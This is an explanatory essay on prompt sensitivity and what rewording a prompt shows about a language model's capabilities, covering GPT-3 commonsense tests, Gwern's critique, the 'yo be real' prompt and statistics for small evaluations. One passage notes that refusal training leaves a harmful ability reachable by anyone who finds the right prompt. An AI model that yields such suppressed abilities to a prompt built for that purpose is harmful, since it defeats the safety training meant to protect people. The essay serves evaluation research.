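# Does rewording a prompt until a language model answers correctly show that it has the capability?

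## What a prompt is and three meanings of "can"

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products that run on such models. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, including instructions, examples and the question itself. The answer often depends on how a person words the question. A model may get a sum or a riddle wrong in one wording and right in another that means the same thing. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity, the degree to which a model's answers or scores change when the prompt changes but the task stays the same.

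Prompt sensitivity makes it hard to find out what a model can do. A tester can keep rewording a question until the model answers correctly, or until it fails. Both results are real, but what they show about the model's capability depends partly on what the tester changed between attempts and partly on what "can" means.

### From prompt to answer

Software called a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) describes the model itself as a mathematical function that takes the list of tokens and gives a score to every token in the vocabulary. A further step turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The software running the model then picks one token, adds it to the end of the list and applies the function again, repeating this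 until the answer is complete.

The picking is called sampling, because the software usually draws the token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If token *i* has score *z* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose only two tokens matter, "yes" with a score of 2 and "no" with a score of 1. At temperature 1, the software picks "yes" 73% of the time. At temperature 0.5 it picks "yes" 88% of the time, and at temperature 2 only 62%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of picking the higher-scoring token approaches 100%. One answer drawn this way is called a run, and at any temperature above zero, two runs of the same prompt can differ. Small differences also grow because each new token becomes part of the text that the model continues, so an answer that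 happens to open with "no" will tend to continue with reasons for "no".

Rewording the prompt gives the function a different list of tokens, which changes the scores themselves. If a rewording changes the scores in the example to 1 for "yes" and 1.5 for "no", then "no" becomes the more likely answer, and at temperature zero the model switches from always answering "yes" to always answering "no".

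Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, measured this kind of shift on six models. They gave each model the beginning of a sentence, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and read off the probabilities of "is" and "are" directly. Then they put the same words inside a question about which word was most likely to come next. The probabilities differed between the two methods, though they would have matched if the models had handled the question perfectly. Agreement got worse as the question moved further from plain continuation, and the direct readings usually gave results at least as good as those from the questions. Those models are old, so we can't infer much about current systems from the size of the gaps, but current models still compute the probability of a token given everything before it.

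Users of a commercial product also see only part of the prompt. Developers often insert their own instructions before the user's first message, so two people who type the same question into two products may be sending different prompts.

### What a tester may do after a wrong answer

Take the question "What is 23 + 34?", which Harding and Sharadin use as their running example, and suppose the model gets it wrong.

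The tester can rerun the same prompt several times to see how often the model answers correctly with that wording, since only the random sampling changes between runs. This is worth doing first. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns that a single failed item may come from unstable generation, an ambiguous question or a fault in the software that reads the answer.

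The tester can instead paraphrase the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?", which means the same thing. If the model now answers correctly repeatedly, the first wording caused the earlier failure.

A hint adds information about the answer or how to reach it. An extreme example is "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model will probably print the right number, but nobody would call that addition. Most hints are subtler, such as a worked example of another sum or an instruction to add the units before the tens. "Think step by step" is a mild hint, because it tells the model how to approach the problem but reveals nothing about this particular sum. Success after a hint shows what the model does with the hint, which may be useful to know, but not what it does without it.

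Finally, the tester may change the task, for instance to "What is 24 + 34?", which changes the correct answer to 58. If the model gets the new sum right, it has still failed the old one, but the tester needs new sums to find out whether success on one sum extends to others.

In practice, testers mix these up. Someone who rewrites a riddle to make it clearer often adds the fact that the reader was supposed to infer, then reports the new version as a paraphrase. Each new wording also means a new run, so a tester who tries each wording once cannot tell whether the answer changed because of the wording or because of random sampling.

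### Some wording, most wordings, every wording

"The model can add two-digit numbers" may mean that it gives the right answer under some wording, that it usually does, or that it does so under every reasonable wording. "Reasonable" excludes garbled or ambiguous questions, and the tester should decide which wordings to exclude before seeing the answers.

People need different claims for different purposes. Harding and Sharadin point out that for a harmful capability, such as producing hate speech, even one situation in which the model does it may be cause for concern, so the weakest claim matters there. A company that puts a model in front of customers cannot choose the customers' words, so it needs something close to the strongest claim. The middle claim is vague without a number. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines a task as within a model's capability when the probability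 of success is above a stated threshold, which separates stable success from lucky guesses.

Each meaning of "can" has its own measure. Best-case accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly under at least one wording tried. Average accuracy is the share of correct answers over all questions and wordings. All-wordings accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly under every wording tried. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) computed all three for 13 models. They switched off random sampling so that only the wording could change the answer.

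A test might have ten questions in five wordings each, with the model answering each wording once. The model might get four questions right in all five wordings, three questions in three wordings, two questions in one, and one question in none. Nine of the ten questions have at least one right answer, so best-case accuracy is 90%. The model gives 20 + 9 + 2 = 31 right answers out of 50, so average accuracy is 62%. It gets only four questions right in every wording, so all-wordings accuracy is 40%. A favorable report could therefore cite 90% and a critical one 40% for the same model, both correctly.

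The two extreme figures also depend on how long the tester kept going. One more wording gives each question another chance to come out right, which can only raise best-case accuracy or leave it alone. It also gives each question another chance to come out wrong, so all-wordings accuracy can only fall or stay put. If the tester in the example had used fewer of the five wordings, picked at random, the expected figures would have been these:

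| Wordings tried | Best-case accuracy | Average accuracy | All-wordings accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 75% | 62% | 49% |
| 3 | 82% | 62% | 43% |
| 4 | 86% | 62% | 40% |
| 5 | 90% | 62% | 40% |

A best-case figure is nearly meaningless without the number of wordings tried. A program that guesses at random among four options averages 25% accuracy, but with five tries per question, it gets at least one right answer on 76% of questions.

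Best-case accuracy is also generous because it allows a different wording for each question. Someone who has to use one wording for all ten questions may not get 90%. With 31 right answers spread over five wordings, the best single wording gives between seven and nine right answers, but the exact number can't be worked out from the three accuracies.

### Competence and performance

Linguists faced a similar problem with people. When a native English speaker says "I swimmed yesterday", nobody concludes from this slip that the speaker lacks the past tense. In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the underlying knowledge, from performance, what a person does with it on a given occasion. The psychologist Firestone (2020) argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that comparisons of people with machines should keep the two apart, as researchers on infants and animals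 already do.

In his examples, accommodating a subject's limitations reveals a capacity in one case and strengthens the evidence against it in the other. Infants know something about gravity, but their poor control of their hands hides it, and they drop toys without seeming to worry about where they will fall. When researchers showed them puppet shows, the infants stared longer at objects that floated without support than at objects resting on a surface. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, which made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

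Firestone found both patterns in image-recognition software. One program labelled a pattern of visual noise "crossword puzzle", which is less absurd than it looks because the program had to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from such labels picked the program's label more often than chance would predict. But networks of the same general type could hardly learn to judge whether two shapes were the same. People learn one such problem from six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million.

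Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, restate the distinction for language models without relying on the word "knowledge". Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. The two can differ, as when a student does well by cheating or a well-prepared student panics and does badly. They describe a study in which people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects across nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen put a few examples into the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. Those examples were a hint in the sense used above, and so was the preparation the people had received.

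The distinction is easy to abuse because a defender can attribute any failure to performance. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) sets a sensible condition that a failure is excusable only if there is a plausible explanation for it that is better than the absence of the ability. Its example is the trouble models had counting the letters in "strawberry". The tokenizer may split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model never receives the individual letters, and the failure resembles poor eyesight more than poor reasoning. Others can check that explanation, unlike the bare claim that the prompt must have been bad.

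Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, object that the distinction does not apply to current language models in the way it applies to people. People struggle with sentences such as "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died", and they struggle more with each extra layer of nesting. Limited working memory explains this well. They argue that there is no reason to think more time or memory would change a language model's behaviour on such sentences, so there is no basis for saying that it has a hidden competence held back by outside limits.

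Against this, Millière and Rathkopf cite cases where extra computation turns failure into success. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, do better on hard mathematics and science questions when they are allowed to write more. One experimental model, given the same question each time, filled a gap in a sentence with the wrong noun after a few internal steps and the right one after more. This evidence concerns reasoning problems, so it does not refute Ziv and colleagues on nested grammar. But it is enough for the thinner definition, which requires only an identifiable obstacle whose removal lets the same model succeed.

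### Capability as reliable success when "trying"

Harding and Sharadin want a definition that neither a lucky guess nor a planted answer can satisfy. They imagine a program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and prints random tokens. UNIFORM has some chance of printing the correct answer to any question, yet it has almost no real capabilities. So success has to be reliable across many questions, but reliability alone is not enough. BERT, a language model from 2018, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but largely by using shortcuts such as checking how many words the two sentences shared. Its scores dropped on sentences where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

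They propose that a model can do X if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever it is trying to do X. By "trying" they mean only that aiming at X is the best explanation of the output, and their test for this doesn't require a view about machine minds. The output should change when the tester changes something that matters to X, and otherwise stay the same. For 23 + 34, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but replacing "+" with "plus" should not. A model instructed to print 57 fails the first check. A model instructed to print a random number between 50 and 60 will eventually fail the second, even if it printed 57 on the first attempt.

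The tester then discards the outputs that do not count as attempts and calculates how often the rest are right. An answer that changes under paraphrase does not count as an attempt, so it is discarded instead of being scored as an error. Applied strictly to the ten questions above, the procedure would discard the five whose answers changed. It would keep the four that were always right, plus the one that was always wrong if the wrong answer was the same each time. The score would then be four out of five, or 80%, on half the questions. Harding and Sharadin say that the evidence weakens as the number of discarded outputs grows, so anyone who uses the method should report that number next to the score.

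Harding and Sharadin also raise an objection to their own account. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly makes it less likely to try, while the ability remains for anyone who finds the right prompt. Suppose the training worked perfectly and no prompt could ever get the model to try. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, and under their definition it would then have an ability that nobody could ever bring out. Most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest also requiring that some action that would lead to success be practically available to the model, where "available" depends on how probable the corresponding output is. The perfectly trained model would then no longer count as having the ability, but capability would become a matter of degree, and someone would still have to say how improbable an output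 may be before it stops counting as something the model can do.

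## GPT-3's failures in 2020 and the search for a prompt that works

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. The company had trained it only to continue text, not yet to follow instructions or hold a conversation as ChatGPT later did. To get an answer, a tester had to write text that the right answer would naturally continue. OpenAI let only selected people use the model that summer, and people soon disagreed about what its mistakes meant.

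### The Marcus and Davis tests

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, asked OpenAI for access to GPT-3 but did not get it. Instead, they tried their questions on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped the questions that the game answered reasonably and kept no record of them. In August 2020 their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay, who did have access, ran the remaining questions on GPT-3 itself. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists all 157 tests, including reruns after typing errors.

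Most items were the opening of a short story for GPT-3 to continue. Summers-Stay ran nearly all of them both at temperature zero, which removes the randomness, and at the settings he preferred. Those were a temperature of 0.7, sampling from only the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability, and a penalty that lowered the scores of tokens that had already appeared often. Marcus and Davis marked a continuation "success" if it was reasonable, "failure" if it was clearly unreasonable, and "flawed" if it was nearly right or barely possible.

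| Story | Temperature 0 | Summers-Stay's settings |
|---|---|---|
| You absentmindedly pour bleach into your cranberry juice and drink it | You are in the hospital (success) | It tastes OK (flawed) |
| The same story with grape juice instead of bleach | You are now dead (failure) | Your brother gives you a look when he catches you (failure) |
| A dining table is wider than the doorway | You remove the door and saw it in half (failure) | You take the table apart (success) |
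| You stir lemonade with a cigarette | The butt gets stuck in the glass (success) | The cigarette keeps falling on the floor, and someone founds a cremation association (failure) |

In total, GPT-3 had 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Marcus and Davis called these numbers "essentially meaningless", because they had written the items to be hard, screened them on the game and left in near-duplicates. They were right, since nobody knows how many questions they dropped, so we can't tell from the tally how often GPT-3 failed at common sense.

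The MIT Technology Review article *GPT-3, Bloviator* presented six selected failures and linked to the full list. The six included the sawn door and the cremation association. Both of these failures depended on the sampling, because GPT-3 had continued the same prompt acceptably at the other setting. A reader of the article would have had to open the list to learn this.

Some of the successes are also weaker than they look. At temperature zero, GPT-3's stories had the drinker going to hospital after drinking bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, and Marcus and Davis scored all three as successes. But the drinker also died after drinking grape juice. GPT-3 therefore fails Harding and Sharadin's check that an answer should change when something relevant changes, and the three successes are poor evidence that it could tell a poison from a drink. In the magazine, Marcus and Davis suggested that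 GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead" because such words often follow sentences like "You are very thirsty. So you drink it." That is plausible, and one would expect it from a system that continues stories, since a story that dwells on a strange ingredient and a blocked nose usually ends badly.

### Gwern Branwen's reply

The writer Gwern Branwen had been experimenting with GPT-3 since June 2020, mostly on poetry and parody. He thought that testers were blaming the model for their own bad prompts, and argued that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence.

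His argument starts from how OpenAI trained the model. The training text came from people who were sometimes ignorant, joking or writing fiction, so a foolish continuation may be the most probable one even when the model could also produce the right answer. Random sampling adds errors, and the tokenizer hides letters and digits. Any of these can make a model answer wrongly despite having the relevant knowledge, but a model without that knowledge will rarely answer correctly, at least when the question has many possible wrong answers. One success therefore outweighs many failures, and a tester should ask "whether any prompt works".

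Gwern compared GPT-3 with a child taking an IQ test. The psychologist has to check that the child speaks the language well, wants to try and is not afraid, because a child can easily fail on purpose but is very unlikely to get a top score by accident. Reporting the score of a child who disliked the examiner would be malpractice. This is a good argument for looking for obstacles before believing a failure. It does not support unlimited rewording, because a psychologist who suspects a bad mood can repeat the test another day but does not rewrite the questions until the child gets them right.

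He had better evidence from tests with many items. On Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, OpenAI's researchers had reported that GPT-3 scored below chance. Better prompts raised the score above 70%. A model can't reach that by luck on a large test with two possible answers, so the first score had understated what GPT-3 could do.

Gwern also pointed out that GPT-3 solved about half of the questions that Marcus and Davis had kept because AI Dungeon failed them. The game's developers had trained their version further on adventure stories and changed the sampling, and he said the first reply in a custom story came from GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor. A failure in the game therefore doesn't necessarily show that GPT-3 would fail. This matters less for the published tests, because Marcus and Davis had the questions rerun on GPT-3 and reported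 the successes. But it is another reason to ignore the tally. If the game and GPT-3 had behaved alike, nearly all 157 tests would have been failures, so the success rate partly measures how different the two were.

### "Yo be real"

The best worked example of a prompt reversing a failure began in July 2020, a month before the Marcus and Davis tests, with Kevin Lacker's *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*. Lacker used the prompt that OpenAI suggested for questions and answers, a short list of factual questions with correct answers. GPT-3 did well on ordinary questions but also answered absurd ones seriously. It answered that the sun has one eye and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When Lacker asked whether it understood these questions, it answered that it did.

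Lacker concluded that GPT-3 didn't quite know how to call a question nonsense. But he warned that another prompt might change this, since his prompt contained no nonsense questions. Every question in it had a proper answer, so continuing the pattern meant answering the next question too.

Nick Cammarata of OpenAI wrote a new opening for the prompt. It described a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and it included two nonsense questions with that reply. With this opening, GPT-3 rejected questions that it had answered for Lacker. The opening was a hint in the sense used here, because it included a warning that nonsense might come up and a reply to use. GPT-3 still had to identify which of the new questions were nonsense.

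Cammarata said he had not tried many prompts and might have been lucky, so Arram Sabeti tested the idea on more questions in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. He first checked the token probabilities for one of Cammarata's successes, the question of how many bonks are in a quoit. The most likely token was "yo", at 36%, followed by "A", at 17.5%. When Sabeti typed the "A" himself, the completion was that a quoit has two bonks. The prompt had fixed the problem at temperature zero, but with random sampling a sizable share of runs could still have gone wrong.

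Sabeti then added more examples of both kinds to the prompt, set the temperature to zero and asked new questions. GPT-3 treated 29 of 36 sensible questions as sensible and 14 of 15 nonsense questions as nonsense. The nonsense question it missed was "How do I calculate the volume of a square?", which people also get wrong. Five of its seven errors on sensible questions came from a group of ten that nobody could be expected to answer, such as what Larry Page's Gmail password is. Without those ten, its score on sensible questions was 24 of 26.

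GPT-3 did well on these questions, which were not in the prompt, so it could separate sense from nonsense at least sometimes. It even distinguished between some similar questions, rejecting one about the number of eyes on a foot but answering that a chicken has two eyes and a spider has eight.

The scoring was slightly generous, however. GPT-3 first replied "yo be real" to "How does a computer hard drive work?" Sabeti noticed that both of his examples beginning with "How" were nonsense, so he added two sensible ones, about changing a tire and about radios. GPT-3 then explained how a hard drive works, and he counted the question as correct, which raised the score from 28 to 29.

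Sabeti also tried eight sensible questions that resembled the nonsense in his prompt, and GPT-3 got six of them wrong. The prompt contained the question about jumping from Hawaii to seventeen, and GPT-3 rejected "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" as nonsense. The prompt also asked where rocks learn to play piano, and GPT-3 rejected the same question about people. Sabeti reported this as overfitting but left the eight questions out of his total, along with five easy comparisons, like the one between the chicken and the spider, that GPT-3 got right. Including all thirteen lowers the score on sensible questions from 81% to 73%. The prompt had brought out a real ability to spot nonsense, but also a cruder habit of rejecting questions that looked like the examples.

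### Why the search needs a limit

Gwern's rule is right about single failures. Lacker's transcript showed how GPT-3 responded after one opening prompt, and a different one was enough to change its responses. Before concluding from a failure that a model lacks an ability, one has to rule out the prompt and the sampling as causes.

The trouble begins when the same reasoning protects the model from every failure. One example proves that some prompt works, but to disprove it a tester would have to try every prompt. GPT-3's vocabulary had about 51,000 tokens, so the number of possible prompts only 20 tokens long is

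$$51{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{94}$$

No tester can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so someone who claims that a model can do a task given the right prompt can always say that prompt hasn't been found yet. The claim is also too easy to satisfy, since some prompts contain the answer.

A tester can avoid this problem by deciding in advance what a prompt may contain, how many prompts to try and how many times to run each. A test can then support or refute a claim such as "none of fifty prompts written under these rules did better than guessing." That result would not prove that the model lacks the ability, but the more varied and competent the prompts were, the harder it is to blame the failure on their wording. Limiting the prompts and runs also reduces the number of lucky successes.

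In practice Gwern was less strict than his slogan and did accept negative evidence. He first checked four common causes of failure (too little room for text, a poor prompt, the tokenizer and random sampling), and only then considered that the model might be unable to do the task. One example was parity, the problem of telling whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or an even number of ones. However many solved examples he put in the prompt, GPT-3 gave the two possible answers almost exactly equal probability. That is much more informative than a wrong answer, because it shows no preference for the right one that a better prompt might have strengthened.

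In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger nost (2021) agreed that prompting greatly underestimates what language models can do, but saw problems with improving the prompts. The person improving a prompt uses their own knowledge of language and the task to diagnose each failure, so the final score reflects that person's abilities as well as the model's. Comparisons with older models also become unfair unless someone puts the same effort into their prompts. Still, nost accepted that a prompt that works on every variation of a task would show that the model really has the ability. Sabeti's test partly met that standard.

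### The search as a defect

Marcus and Davis had expected the reply that a better prompt might work, and they tried one themselves in *GPT-3, Bloviator*. They put the grape-juice story after an introduction explaining that some mixtures are dangerous and others fine, and offered two options, dangerous or safe, from which GPT-3 chose "safe".

Marcus and Davis answered that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. This is a strong objection to relying on GPT-3. They knew that grape juice is harmless, so they could tell when they had found a good prompt. But if one wording yields "dead" and another "safe", a person who needs to ask whether a mixture is safe can't tell which answer is right.

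Unreliability is a weaker objection to the claim that GPT-3 had the knowledge in some form. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 had "no sense whatsoever" of how words relate to the world, and unreliability alone does not establish that. Their reworded prompt does not establish that GPT-3 had such a sense either, because a guess between two options is right half the time. If GPT-3 had switched to "dangerous" when the same prompt named bleach instead of grape juice, its success with grape juice would have been some evidence of knowledge.

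In June 2022, Marcus's *What does it mean when an AI fails?* gave another example of a prompt that worked on some questions but not others. The phrase "Let's think step by step" had just become popular because it raised GPT-3's scores on some well-known sets of problems. Davis added it to a question about when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again. GPT-3 answered nine months, on the grounds that someone must bury the cow and a new cow must be born. One failure doesn't invalidate the higher scores, but it shows that the phrase didn't always lead to a correct answer.

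### Scott Alexander's retest and his bet

By then the dispute had moved on to whether larger models would stop making these mistakes. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *My Bet*, also in June 2022, that they would. As evidence, he tested a newer version of GPT-3 on prompts that Marcus had published as failures. It got between five and seven right out of nine that GPT-2 had failed, and by his scoring 4.5 out of six from the magazine article.

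Alexander used the original wordings for these counts, but he reworded some of the prompts that GPT-3 still failed. One prompt said the speaker had left some keys in a pub and gone home, and ended "My keys are now". GPT-3's completion put them in a purse. Alexander objected that "now" suggests the keys have moved, which is a fair explanation. In GPT-3's completion of his first rewording, the keys were gone by morning. GPT-3 answered that they were on the table in the bar only when he asked directly where they were.

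Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, responded by rerunning their whole set, now 80 tests at one setting. The new version succeeded on 50%, compared with 45% in 2020. Some answers had got worse. The old version had correctly said there were seven frogs on a log after two left and three joined, but the new one said five. Davis and Marcus pointed out that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could detect improvements but not declines.

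The full list from 2020 strengthens this objection. The original GPT-3 had already handled two of Alexander's six examples, the table and the lemonade, at its other setting, so a retest of the unchanged model could have "fixed" a third of the list. But the rerun doesn't prove stagnation either. With 80 tests, chance alone typically moves such a percentage by five or six points, and Davis and Marcus themselves noticed far fewer bizarre answers. In *How Not to Test GPT-3* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), they added that six examples are too few to measure the improvement from one flawed system to another.

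Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected them to succeed, but he doubted that such failures showed a missing faculty. He had asked a five-year-old Marcus's questions. The child got 73% right and GPT-3 got 63%, yet few people would say that a five-year-old has no model of the world.

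Alexander's forecast held up on the listed errors. In March 2023, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) reported that GPT-4 answered all 15 questions from Alexander's essay correctly, although some commenters suspected that OpenAI had trained it on them. This is evidence that the errors were not permanent limits of language models, but it doesn't show what GPT-3 could have done in 2020 with a better prompt, since GPT-4 was a different model.

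The formal bet was about image generators. A reader called Vitor had argued that they could not combine the parts of a description correctly without a real model of the world, and Alexander bet him $100 that they would do so by June 2025. They agreed on five prompts, including an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. The best available model would get ten attempts at each prompt, and Alexander would win if it produced at least one picture that was right in every detail for three of the five. The rules therefore allowed a search for a success, but a limited one. The limit mattered early on, when Google's PARTI model managed two prompts but got a third right only on the eleventh attempt.

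In September 2022 Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that another Google model, Imagen, had succeeded on three of the five prompts. He had judged the pictures himself and had counted a robot in a little hat as a farmer. Readers protested, and professional evaluators at the data company Surge accepted only one of the three, so he withdrew the claim. As he recounted in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, the evaluators gave DALL-E 3 two out of five in January 2024, and ChatGPT's image generator got all five on June 1, 2025, with only one attempt at each prompt. Gwern Branwen, whom the bettors had named as referee, agreed that Alexander had won. Alexander conceded that the judges had been right about the earlier models, which had got some pictures right by coincidence.

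## The grizzly bear question of 2022

In August 2022, before GPT-4 was released, the user Algon asked readers of LessWrong, a forum that often discusses AI, *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do*. One commenter proposed questions whose logical answer conflicts with good advice, such as whether you can infer causation from correlation, pat a wild grizzly bear, or discriminate among job candidates by race. GPT-3 had struggled with such questions even when the prompt told it to answer logically. The commenter predicted that GPT-4 would score no more than 90% on a suitable set unless the prompt contained many worked examples.

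A second commenter replied that the questions were badly worded and tried other wordings on text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The commenter first replaced "Can you" with "Is it possible to" and ran the job-candidates question five times. Some answers were that discrimination is possible but illegal, and others covered only the law. GPT-3 answered the bear question correctly in 2 of 10 runs.

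The next prompt kept "Can you" but began with "Interpret the questions to be only about logical possibility." GPT-3 then got 4 of 5 right on the job candidates and 0 of 10 on the bear. This instruction was closer to the original proposal, which included telling the model to give logically correct answers.

Nobody in the exchange reported a count for the plain question, "Can you pat a wild grizzly bear?", so we can't tell whether either rewording helped. The predictor had not run the three examples, partly because their free access to GPT-3 had expired.

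Another test in the same thread included the missing comparison. Someone told GPT-3 to assume that "mouse" means "world" and asked whether a mouse or a rat is bigger. GPT-3 answered "mouse" in 2 of 15 runs with the instruction and "rat" in all 15 runs without it. The commenter called this a hint of ability, which is about right, because if the instruction had made no difference, two "mouse" answers among the 30 runs would both have come from the instructed runs 24% of the time.

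### What the two sides wanted from a test

The predictor thought that a tester should set a task and see whether the model can do it, without changing the task to make it fairer to the model. Each question was supposed to have a clear answer while everything around it suggested the opposite answer. Rewording a question to remove this conflict will get better answers, but it also removes the difficulty. The predictor also wanted to give a general recipe for questions that GPT-3 gets wrong, rather than "a few overfit examples".

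The other commenter wanted a task that makes sense to a person, and denied trying to be fair to the model. One could also ask for two plus two and demand the answer "six hundred and fifty five", the commenter argued, but nobody would care if a model failed at that. In the commenter's view, the question to GPT-3 was ambiguous because "can" has several meanings, and GPT-3 had resolved the ambiguity in an acceptable way.

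People do use "can" like this. Harvard (2017) described an experiment in which the psychologists Cushman and Phillips studied reactions to immoral and impossible events. Cushman said people call immoral or irrational acts impossible because, for practical purposes, such acts aren't worth considering. Someone who answers "no" about the bear may just be giving advice.

Newer evidence also suggests that unclear prompts make models look worse than they are. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) compared full instructions with minimal prompts that left out the task or the permitted answers. Full instructions raised scores, and the study traced much of the models' instability to vague prompts rather than a basic inability to do the task.

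But the comparison with "six hundred and fifty five" goes too far. No explanation of what the tester meant would lead a sensible person to that answer, whereas most people would agree that patting a grizzly is possible once they knew the question wasn't about safety.

The predictor later regretted complaining about the rewording, which they said was fine. They had objected to an attitude, which they might have misread, that one should adjust a question until GPT-3 gets it right. They also allowed that the recipe might be slightly wrong, and that unwise acts might confuse GPT-3 more than illegal ones. But they pointed out that GPT-3 was still unreliable in the other commenter's own tests. This was plainly true of the bear question. Its ambiguity was a good reason to reword it, but could not explain why GPT-3 kept failing afterwards.

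### How much ten runs can show

A confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit an observed count reasonably well. Suppose GPT-3 has the same probability *p* of answering the bear question correctly on every run. The probability of ten failures in a row is then $(1-p)^{10}$. If *p* is 10%, this happens 35% of the time, so ten failures would be unremarkable. If *p* is 50%, it happens about once in a thousand tries. The usual 95% interval ends where the probability drops to 2.5%:

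$$(1-p)^{10} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.025^{1/10} \approx 0.31$$

A score of 0 out of 10 is therefore consistent with any success rate from 0 to 31%. For a score of 2 out of 10, the upper end of the range is the success rate at which a score of 2 or lower would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower end is the rate at which a score of 2 or higher would have that probability. Statisticians call this range the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval.

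Many reports use a simpler formula, which takes the observed share $\hat{p}$ of *n* answers and adds and subtracts

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

This formula rests on the central limit theorem (CLT), which describes averages of large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed by simulation that it usually understates the uncertainty of small tests. They prefer the Wilson interval, another standard method, or a Bayesian one, because the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary. The methods give these results for the counts in the thread, and for a larger test with 90 right answers out of 100:

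| Right answers | Exact | Wilson | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 (bear, "Is it possible") | 3 to 56% | 6 to 51% | −5 to 45% |
| 4 of 5 (job candidates, "logical possibility") | 28 to 99% | 38 to 96% | 45 to 115% |
| 0 of 10 (bear, "logical possibility") | 0 to 31% | 0 to 28% | 0 to 0% |
| 90 of 100 | 82 to 95% | 83 to 94% | 84 to 96% |

The simple formula fails badly on the first three rows. It allows success rates below zero and above 100%, and it rules out any success by GPT-3 after ten failures.

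The exact intervals for the bear question overlap so much that we can't say which wording was better. Four successes in five runs on the job-candidate question are consistent even with a success rate below one in three. Comparing the two questions is more informative. If both had been equally hard under the "logical possibility" instruction, all four successes would have fallen among the five job-candidate runs only about 0.4% of the time. GPT-3 almost certainly did better on the job-candidate question than on the bear question with the same instruction.

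### More runs or more questions

Running the bear question a thousand times would measure GPT-3's success rate on it to within about three percentage points, but would not show whether GPT-3 could answer a question about swimming with crocodiles or lying to a judge. The prediction was about questions of this kind in general, so trying new questions tests it much better than rerunning old ones.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this precise by treating the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population. In the grizzly dispute, the predictor's recipe describes that population. Let *B* be the variance of the model's success rates between questions, and *W* the average variance between runs of the same question. If a tester runs each of *n* questions *K* times, the variance of the final score is

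$$\frac{1}{n}\left(B + \frac{W}{K}\right)$$

Adding questions shrinks both terms, while adding runs per question shrinks only the second. In Miller's example, the success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, which makes *B* 1/12 and *W* 1/6. If a tester collected 100 answers to a single question, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true average over all such questions, would be 29 percentage points. With one answer to each of 100 questions, it would be 5 points.

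Measurements on real models support the same conclusion. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence intervals by at most 23%, and by 14% for the typical model. Counting every run as independent evidence made the intervals for new problems about half as wide as they should have been. They used a low temperature of 0.3, and repetition would matter more at settings where answers vary more.

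Psychologists have known about this mistake since at least 1973, when Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" of testing a few words or sentences and drawing conclusions about language in general. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) applied the lesson to a well-known result that models do worse on school mathematics problems when the names and numbers change. Once they allowed for differences between questions, only 8 of the 20 models they retested showed a statistically significant change.

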